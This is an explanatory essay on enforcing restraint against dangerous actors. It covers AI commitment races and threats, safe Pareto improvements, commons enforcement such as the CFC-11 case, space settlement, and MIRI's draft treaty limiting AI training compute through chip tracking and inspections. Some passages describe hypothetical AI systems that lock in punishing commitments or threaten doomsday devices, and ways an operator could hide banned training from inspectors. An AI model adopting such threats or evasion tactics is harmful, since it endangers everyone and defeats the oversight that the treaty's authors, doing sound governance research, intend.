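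Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early, before they have thought carefully, and hasty commitments can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for fair division, but they can give different answers. When the systems meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and neither can back out of the war that follows.

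The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler case in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and a delay keeps either from seeing the other's move in time. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if it clashed with the other's, but an opponent who knew about this promise would demand more.

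Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He replies that AI systems could commit far more firmly than people can, by altering their own code, and could make their commitments easier to believe. Some would also be harder to retaliate against. He is not certain that the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a way for artificial superintelligence to avoid such conflicts, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the method might prevent disaster when two sides' demands overlap slightly.

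A coalition that commits to refusing threats should define a threat narrowly, because a rule against yielding to unfair demands could start a war with someone who has a different idea of fairness. It could instead refuse to yield to anyone who threatens mass destruction, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

### How much executed threats could cost

Threats can be about things other than the end of the world. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, gives an example in which Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses, animals suffer, and if he agrees, the resources go to something he does not value at all. Either way, he would probably prefer a world where Alice had never existed.

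Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value if bad things weigh much more than good ones, or take far fewer resources to make. Suppose that 1% of resources go into carrying out threats and the rest into good things. If each unit spent on threats does ten times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the future loses about a tenth of its value. If it does a hundred times as much, the harm cancels out all the good.

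They consider several kinds of moral view, assuming that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources. A mostly great future still seems likely to them only if value has an upper limit, goods and bads add up to a single total, and bads do not count very heavily. On the other views, it seems unlikely or at best uncertain. Extortion could also do damage even if no one carries out a threat, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to people who do.

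They do not estimate how likely any of this is, and they say they have not studied threats in depth. Little has been written publicly about threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them. They conclude that preventing value-destroying threats is worth trying hard for, even if that requires some sacrifice, but they doubt that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last.

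### Making a carried-out threat harmless

A coalition that cannot prevent every threat may be able to reduce the harm from those it fails to prevent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war. Neither parliament knows what the commissions will do, and the parliaments may not agree on a fair division.

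The parliaments can still improve matters by giving the commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and a country claims the desert by sending its leader alone. Each commission must also treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war.

| | Both claim | Only one claims | Neither claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' payoffs, with armies | −3 each | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 1 each |
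| Countries' payoffs, with leaders only | 1 each | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Payoffs the commissions act on, with leaders only | −3 each | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 1 each |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Where those choices would have started a war, the countries' leaders now have a harmless quarrel. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no party worse off however the game would have gone. In the symmetric equilibrium, each country claims the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1 without either giving up bargaining power.

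Nobody has to police the desert, but each parliament must be able to see the other's instructions and make its own conditional on them. Otherwise one country could send an army against a rival that had none. Some promises are easier to check because the other side can detect a breach by watching what happens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study such promises in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, including disarmament, which they define as a commitment not to take certain actions.

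In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and substantially larger. In an example based on Chicken, the players agree to play a symbolic version of the game and then to carry out actions and payments that depend on its result. Each player now loses 2 in a crash instead of 9. When one player dares and the other swerves, the loser gets 3 instead of 1 and the winner still gets 5.

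A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. The potential victim gives its negotiating AI a new goal, such as preventing the destruction of some worthless object, and makes the AI as likely to give in to threats against the object as to threats against people. If destroying the object is also slightly less burdensome for the threatener than carrying out the original threat, the threatener has a reason to threaten the object instead.

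In Christiano's example, if the majority pays one time in five and the minority carries out 60% of the threats that the majority refuses, the majority keeps about 42 units on average. If the minority instead destroys only the worthless object, the majority's average rises to about 89. The minority also gains slightly, from 10.3 units to 10.8, because it no longer dies along with everyone else.

But the minority started with one unit, so threatening is still very profitable, and it has become safer. Before, a minority that was certain to carry out its threat needed a 2% chance of payment to justify the risk. With a harmless substitute, almost any chance is enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises a version of this problem, in which parties demand more because they expect conflict to do less damage. It suggests that each side will join such a scheme only if joining does not lead the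 other to raise its demands. A coalition that adopted surrogate goals would also need to penalise the threats themselves, or it could face many more of them.

Other obstacles could keep AI systems from using these methods. The two sides might insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. Surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before making its other commitments. A developer could rule them out by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal even if that would help.

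The Center on Long-Term Risk's alternative, renegotiation, leaves the parties' goals unchanged. For example, one AI might demand half of the control over a future superintelligence, while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if it does not get it. Both keep their demands, but each pledges to fight without doomsday devices if talks fail and the other has made the same pledge. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, programs that can condition their behaviour on one another would each choose to join agreements of this kind. One assumption is that nobody expects an opponent who stays out to bargain harder against those who join. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that the ability to inspect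 another AI's code also has a drawback, since it can make aggressive commitments more credible as well as cooperative ones.

None of these agreements restrains an actor that wants the destruction itself. Against such an actor, a majority that disables the weapon half the time keeps about 50 units on average, regardless of its agreements with everyone else.

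## Can a coalition protect a shared resource from someone willing to use it up?

Using up a shared resource usually takes years, so a coalition has more time to respond than it would against a bomb or a gamble with everyone's survival. Economists call a resource a commons when it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest, as with fisheries, pastures and the atmosphere. Enforcement tends to work on a commons when the damage builds up slowly and leaves a trace that others can measure, and whoever causes it wants something the coalition can withhold.

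A coalition can detect violations less reliably and still protect a resource if the damage is slow. If monitors miss a gamble with the world's survival, they may not get another chance. But a fleet that overfishes this year will probably overfish next year too, so monitors who miss it once can still catch it later. If they have a 30% chance of noticing each year, they have an 83% chance of noticing within five years and a 97% chance within ten.

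The coalition has to act before the resource fails. Suppose a fish stock can lose 30% and still recover. If cheats remove an extra 3% of the original stock each year, the coalition has ten years to find and stop them, but only two years if they remove 15% a year.

### Small fines and close neighbours

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had looked after pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine. Cheating was easy to detect because cows are easy to count, and a villager who cheated had to go on living there.

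Ostrom found that in the arrangements that lasted, the monitors were usually users of the resource or answered to the users. Penalties started small and grew with the seriousness and repetition of the offence, a pattern she called graduated sanctions. This is nearly the opposite of Becker's advice to catch few offenders and punish them heavily. Ostrom's explanation is that most users will keep a rule as long as they believe others are keeping it. A small fine shows the offender that somebody is watching, and it reassures everyone else. A ruinous fine for taking extra water in a dry year could turn a farmer against the arrangement.

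The communities Elinor Ostrom studied each had 50 to 15,000 users, who lived in a single country and depended heavily on the resource. Such users have a lot to lose besides the fine, so it is unclear how well small fines would work on states, or on firms that can move elsewhere.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, nevertheless uses similar escalating responses between states. When a country breaks its commitments, the other members can offer help, then issue a caution, and finally suspend some of its rights under the treaty.

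### How air samples exposed a banned gas

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, carry chlorine into the upper atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol required its members to end almost all CFC production by 2010. Since 2006, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked the gas, but researchers expected the leaks to shrink as the stock ran down.

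Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. Most of the team worked at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere. The slowdown could have had a natural cause, because air circulation affects how quickly CFC-11 breaks down in the upper atmosphere.

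But the team had two other clues. The difference in concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, which produces most emissions, and the Southern Hemisphere had grown by 50%. Autumn air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii that contained more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases, but only after 2012. Wind records linked those samples to eastern Asia.

The team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although changes in air circulation could account for as much as half of that. Old products were an unlikely source, because the fraction of their gas that leaks each year would have had to double over 15 years. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it.

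Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced at least 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They measured pollution plumes that reached stations in South Korea and Japan and used wind data to work out where the air had come from.

Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had sent researchers posing as buyers to Chinese foam makers. According to EIA's *Blowing It* (2018), 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. Producers and traders told the researchers that most Chinese foam makers still used it, because it was better and cheaper than the legal alternatives.

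China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. The inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied. China says the authorities still made arrests, seized material and demolished production facilities, according to a summary by the science news service idw.

*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that global emissions fell by 26% in a single year. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) combines the results of both studies.

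| Emissions in thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise (2008–2012) | 56 | 7.2 |
| During the rise (2014 to 2017 or 2018) | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The world totals are uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes either way, but much of that comes from uncertainty about how long CFC-11 survives in the air. That uncertainty affects every year alike, so researchers know the rise and fall better than the totals.

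The violation began around 2013, and scientists made it public about five years later, in May 2018. Emissions were back to their earlier level in 2019, roughly a year after that, but the studies that confirmed the correction did not appear until February 2021.

Montzka and colleagues think that enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall in emissions. Emissions had returned to their earlier level before the end of 2019, too early for the pandemic to be the cause. How much the publicity contributed is uncertain, because NOAA dates the decline in eastern China's production to 2017 and 2018, and part of it may have come before anyone outside knew of the violation.

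The researchers needed only 13 remote sites to monitor the whole world's emissions, without entering any factories. But air sampling on that scale can show that somebody is cheating without showing who. NOAA says nobody has identified the regions responsible for the rest of the excess because there are too few stations. In this case, the coalition also needed stations near the source, undercover buyers and a government willing to act against its own firms.

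The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that scientists are also losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, as Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports. The shrinking network measures ozone, not CFC-11, but the warning shows how a coalition can neglect its monitoring while its treaty appears to be working.

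### Shutting outsiders out of trade

A country that stays out of an environmental treaty usually benefits from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. The Montreal Protocol makes this harder by forbidding its members to trade CFCs, or products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett attributes much of the treaty's success to these restrictions. An outsider loses little trade when few countries have joined, but once most large markets have joined, a country loses more by staying out than by joining, and each new member increases the loss for those still outside. Members then rarely have to carry out the threat to restrict trade. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined.

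Countries had reasons to join besides the trade restrictions. Industry developed substitutes for most uses of CFCs at a modest cost, and a fund set up in 1990 pays developing countries to switch. This makes it hard to say how many would have joined without the threat of restrictions.

The restrictions also worked only indirectly in the CFC-11 case, because China was already a member. The illegal producers were small enough to ignore the treaty and hide from inspectors, but the Chinese government had its trade and reputation to protect. A coalition of states can sometimes rely on a government to police the reckless firms it has power over, if that government has more to lose than the firms do.

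The economist William Nordhaus estimated how large a trade penalty would be needed to enforce climate policy, where restraint costs much more. *Climate Clubs* (2015) simulates 15 regions, each deciding whether to join a club whose members set a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

Without a tariff, the only stable clubs barely cut emissions. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of around 2% or 3% was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50, it took about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff, the highest rate tested, left many regions outside.

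A higher carbon price makes the club more expensive to join, so the club needs a higher tariff on countries that stay out. Up to a point, the tariff benefits the countries that charge it, which makes the threat more believable than one that would hurt both sides. But the simulations assume that outsiders do not retaliate with their own tariffs, and Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to remove their right to do so. A trade war would raise the cost to members and could break up the club.

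In this model, a country joins the coalition because it would lose more from the tariff than it gains by polluting. If using up a resource were worth far more to a country than its foreign trade, no tariff would persuade it to join.

### When correction comes too late

The CFC-11 violation took about six years to correct, and the ozone layer could absorb the damage because the excess was small compared with past emissions. Emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s and rose by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012. If the extra production had continued, it would have added about 300 parts per trillion of chlorine to the atmosphere by 2100. Montzka and colleagues expect the actual addition to stay below 60 parts per trillion, less than 2.5% of the chlorine from other gases, as long as production does not restart.

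By 2019, some of the damage could no longer be undone. Foam makers had probably sealed much of the gas into insulation, where it will leak out for many years. Estimates of how much they added to the world's stock range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes, an increase of roughly 6% to 45%. Enforcement stopped the production, but it cannot easily recover the gas from the walls of finished buildings.

A coalition would fare worse with a resource that fails suddenly. A fishery can collapse within a few seasons once the stock falls below the level at which it can replace itself. If the coalition takes six years to respond, its penalties will come after the collapse. They can still deter others from emptying other fisheries, if any remain.

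A treaty also protects a resource only from the uses it covers. The Montreal Protocol does not limit production of the chemicals it restricts when they are used as feedstock (raw material for making other chemicals) (Reimann, Western and Lickley, 2026, *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*). Countries only have to report the amounts. Earlier estimates assumed that about 0.5% of the feedstock escapes into the air, but the new projection is 3.6%. According to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, this could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. Nobody has to break the treaty for that to happen, so better enforcement of the existing rules would not prevent it.

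Withholding trade works only if the user wants to trade. The foam makers used CFC-11 to make money, and they would have switched to another gas that made more. An actor with "locust" values wants the consumption itself, so a tariff or a fine affects it only by reducing its means to consume. An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested that real rivals would more likely be half-locusts. Carlsmith replied that constraining the competition would still be the remedy. But a half-locust also wants other things, which gives the coalition something to bargain with and would probably make enforcement easier. Against a full locust, the coalition has to take away the means of consumption or block access to the resource.

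### The race to settle space

Space settlement is an extreme case, because the resource is enormous and most of it may be out of any enforcer's reach. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of colonists who spread from one star system to the next and choose at each stop how much of the local resources to use for launching new ships. Those who use more can send more or faster ships, and so reach the next systems first. After many stops, the colonists at the frontier are mostly descendants of those who used the most, whatever their ancestors hoped to do with the systems they settled. The race could therefore use up much of what the colonists set out to gain.

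Competitors who dislike this waste could agree to travel more slowly, but a locust would refuse. Carlsmith adds that a locust would gladly build weapons, so the others could not negotiate an end to an arms race with it either.

The coalition would then have to stop the locust by force, and distance makes that difficult. Suppose a ship leaves for a star 100 light years away at 99% of the speed of light. Light from the launch takes 100 years to arrive and the ship takes 101, so anyone living near that star gets about one year's warning. At 99.9%, they get about five weeks. A patrol that leaves the launch site a year later at the same speed arrives a year after the ship, so a star with no inhabitants would be undefended.

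Enforcement therefore has to happen before the launch. While everyone lives in one solar system, a coalition could plausibly watch the few places able to send a fast ship to another star. But each new settlement could become another launch site, and even the fastest message might take decades or centuries to reach it. So the coalition would need to send its rules, and some means of enforcing them, with the first ships.

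The coalition would also be under pressure to hurry. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk points out that a race to launch early disadvantages people who want to reflect first and makes it harder to get protections in place everywhere.

If locusts could take only what nobody else had settled, a coalition would not need to police every launch. The commenter puts an 80% chance on defence mostly beating attack in space, because attackers have to use a lot of resources to cross vast distances. Whoever reaches a star system first could therefore hold it by using a small part of its resources for defence, unless the attacker was willing to use far more. However, the most efficient large structures in space might be unable to dodge incoming projectiles, which would force settlers to choose between building efficiently and building safely. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people often tell him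 they are about defence in space.

Even if the commenter is right, strong defences protect only what a settler already holds. They also give everyone more reason to race, because whoever arrives first can easily keep what they claim. A cautious coalition could feel safe at home and still lose most of the unclaimed systems to a locust that travelled faster.

A coalition may also face rivals it never had a chance to police. Another audience member asked Carlsmith what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained its own competition met aliens that had not. He answered that the restrained civilisation would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race. He doubts this will come up, because he suspects life is so rare that nobody else is within reach.

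A coalition could not defend itself against someone able to set off vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space. The destruction would spread at nearly the speed of light and give its victims almost no warning, so the coalition would need policing everywhere to prevent it. The commenter guesses, partly from second-hand reports, that there is about a 40% chance that causing vacuum decay is physically possible.

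Suppose there are a million settlements, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per century that somebody triggers the collapse before the police can stop them. The chance that nobody in any settlement triggers it in a given century is about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the police would have to reduce the risk in each settlement to about one in a hundred million per century.

The expansion of the universe offers some protection. Sufficiently distant galaxies are moving apart so quickly that nothing that starts in one, including a collapse, will ever reach the other. Settlements that far apart would not need to trust each other's police, but the coalition could never enforce its rules across that distance.

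## How would a treaty find a forbidden AI project?

Several companies are trying to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is much better than people at every cognitive task. This is the leading real example of a gamble with everyone's survival, because whoever succeeds could gain enormous power, while everyone shares the risk that nobody can control the result.

The most detailed plan for stopping this gamble comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects ASI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fifteen-article treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues published a 16-page version in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July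 2026. They say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, the same as the minority's risk per round in the ten-round example. They believe the treaty would hold back ASI if governments adopted it today, but admit that governments do not yet have the will to do so.

### What the draft forbids

A ban on dangerous AI would ideally depend on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The draft therefore limits how much computation a developer may use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate this number in advance, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

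A training run below 10²² FLOP needs no permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code, give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to its training data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the staff can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs above 10²⁴ are illegal, though the staff can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

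The upper limit is below what leading developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary*, GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ in 2023. The draft would let people keep using such models, partly because many developers have published theirs and nobody can recall the copies. But it would forbid training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

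The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s at a site that the coalition monitors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Running at a realistic speed, they would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners of larger clusters could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers do now. Scher and colleagues describe all these numbers as guesses, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

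### Cheating at a site the inspectors know

An operator could disguise a banned training run as ordinary work, such as running an existing model for customers. The draft would put inspectors at the monitored sites, along with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. Training with 2025 methods moves far more data between chips than running a model does, so the coalition could require connections between chips that are fast enough to run models but too slow to train large ones.

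Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to check that it gave the same results. Even a small sample can expose a long run. Suppose an operator disguises a banned run as 1,000 separate jobs, and inspectors rerun a random 1% of all jobs. If a rerun always exposes a false declaration, the operator's chance of escaping detection is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. However, a single trick that fooled the rerun would protect all 1,000 jobs. Where inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

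Other designs need fewer people on site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster, without requiring rival states to trust the same processor. The fingerprints would be raw evidence of what the chips did, which inspectors would still have to check against the rules.

Chips could also enforce the rules by reporting what they are running, or by shutting down unless several governments renewed their licences. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that it would take two to five years to develop ideal versions, which could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. Weaker versions might take only months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then and thought two to five years was still realistic. Their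 plan therefore starts with inspectors and adds enforcement by chips later. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years once the coalition had located them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these approaches into six layers. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to be largely independent. If they were fully independent and each caught half of all violations, together they would catch about 98%.

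*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could verify several kinds of AI agreement, including some less drastic than a halt. These groups overlap. Scher is one of the report's 27 authors, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage worked on both the report and the six-layer design. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight treaty proposals and finds that many recur. Because so few people work on the problem, that agreement is weaker evidence for the measures than it looks.

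### Finding a hidden cluster

None of these tools can check a cluster that nobody has found. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly excludes undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues devote a long appendix to finding them, and how easy they are to find depends mostly on the size of the cluster.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When the coalition plans to have registered such clusters | How hard they are to find |
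|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

For most cluster sizes, the planned date falls just before a cluster could finish a banned training run that began on the treaty's first day. Monitors took five years to expose the CFC-11 violation and still prevented most of the damage, but a delay of two days in finding a cluster could be too long. Scher and colleagues want states to start looking for clusters before the treaty takes effect, which would help. Their deadlines are inconsistent, since the treaty gives states 120 days to gather every covered cluster into declared sites and the appendix allows two years for the smallest.

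A government can look for clusters on its own territory by making owners report them, checking sales records, questioning the technicians who build data centres, buying up chips, and running sting operations against smugglers. But if the government itself is hiding a cluster, these methods would all fail together, because it controls most of them.

Foreign inspectors would depend on evidence that the country's government can't control. Satellites can see the substations and waste heat of a site with 10,000 chips or more. They are less reliable at 1,000, and in the appendix Scher and colleagues do not rely on them below that. They suggest visiting places with unusually high power use, such as aluminium smelters, in case one has been converted into a data centre. Chip makers' sales records and whistleblowers are the methods they consider very useful even for the smallest clusters. The draft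 treaty therefore requires states to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

CFC-11 spread around the world, but a data centre's heat and power use stay local, so somebody has to look in the right place to detect them.

A state that suspects another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search anyone who left in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the coalition's council changed the limit. If intelligence had narrowed the location of a hidden cluster to 200 buildings, 20 inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it. Inspections are therefore much better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

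These inspections also have a political weakness. The council must approve each one unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. A refusal would look suspicious, and both powers would still spy on each other, but a cluster of 1,000 chips needs only 12 days.

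A cheat could also spread the chips out, for example by putting about 1,000 H100s in 63 sites with 16 each. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but satellite images would show nothing unusual at any of the sites. The draft therefore bans research into training methods that would work across scattered sites, and requires states to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales. MIRI published a study in April 2026 of how a coalition might catch such an operation.

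### Following the chips from the factory

A coalition could monitor AI chips more easily if it tracked them continuously from production onward. The supply chain has several choke points, where a coalition could monitor a few companies instead of the whole industry. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Two or three firms dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, which would need monitoring too.

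Under the draft, coalition staff would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and would have to account for broken ones until inspectors had watched them being destroyed. Factories that the coalition could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

This would not account for chips that have already disappeared. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s. If each smuggled chip were as powerful as an H100, the coalition could find 99% of those 450,000 chips and still miss enough for four clusters of 1,000.

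Existing efforts to track chips are a response to this smuggling problem. In one method, a server at a known location sends a chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it can produce. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This works only as long as nobody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

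The Chip Security Act, a bill before the United States Congress, would require chip makers to verify the location of exported AI chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to journalists' requests to confirm his account. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia later announced it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology.

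The Chip Security Act asks for much less than a treaty would need. It covers exported chips, so it would not help China check chips inside the United States. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader with no legal background, quotes a March 2026 version that gives the government a year to impose the requirement and lets officials choose between several methods, including periodic audits. Rehman points out that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the chips first. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it.

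Under a separate American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide a certain amount of remote computing to companies based in China and some other countries (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, about 47 times the draft treaty's limit of 16.

| Part of the system | State of development in late 2026 |
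|---|---|
| Legal thresholds based on training FLOP | In force in the European Union at 10²⁵, where they trigger extra duties and not a ban |
| Licences for exporting AI chips | In force in the United States |
| Satellite searches for large data centres | Possible now |
| Location tracking of chips | Nvidia has the technology and plans to require it of some foreign cloud providers |
| Fingerprints of cluster traffic | A published research method |
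| On-chip controls that could resist a state | Still to be developed, with an estimate of two to five years |
| International inspectors, the list of approved methods and checks on researchers | On paper only |

### How better methods wear down the limits

All of this assumes that dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed limit on FLOP becomes weaker each year. Suppose training a model with a given capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the draft's upper limit. If the requirement falls to a third each year, it will reach 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years (ln(100)/ln(3)). It will reach 10²² after about 8.4 years, when anyone with 16 H100s could train such a model in a week without asking permission.

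| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | Years until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes later training stages, and estimates a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training. This may exaggerate progress, because developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the requirement falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold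 or more, but different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

Scher and colleagues chose the 10²⁴ FLOP limit with the methods of mid-2025 in mind and expected it to weaken. If training efficiency triples each year, a run at the limit in December 2026 would match one that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. If efficiency grows 16-fold each year, the run would match one that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁵ that MIRI gives as a minimum for GPT-4.

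The coalition could respond by lowering its limits. The head of its technical staff could do so immediately for 30 days, and the change would last if the United States and China agreed. To stay equally strict, the 16-chip hardware limit would also have to fall, to a single H100 within two and a half years at the threefold rate, or within one year at the 16-fold rate. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

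### Why the draft restricts research

The draft cannot keep lowering the limits, so it is also meant to stop the methods from improving. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Coalition staff would sort such work into research that scientists may do under supervision and research that nobody may do. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases, would remain unrestricted.

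Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. Another approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start, in which case counting chips would give no warning.

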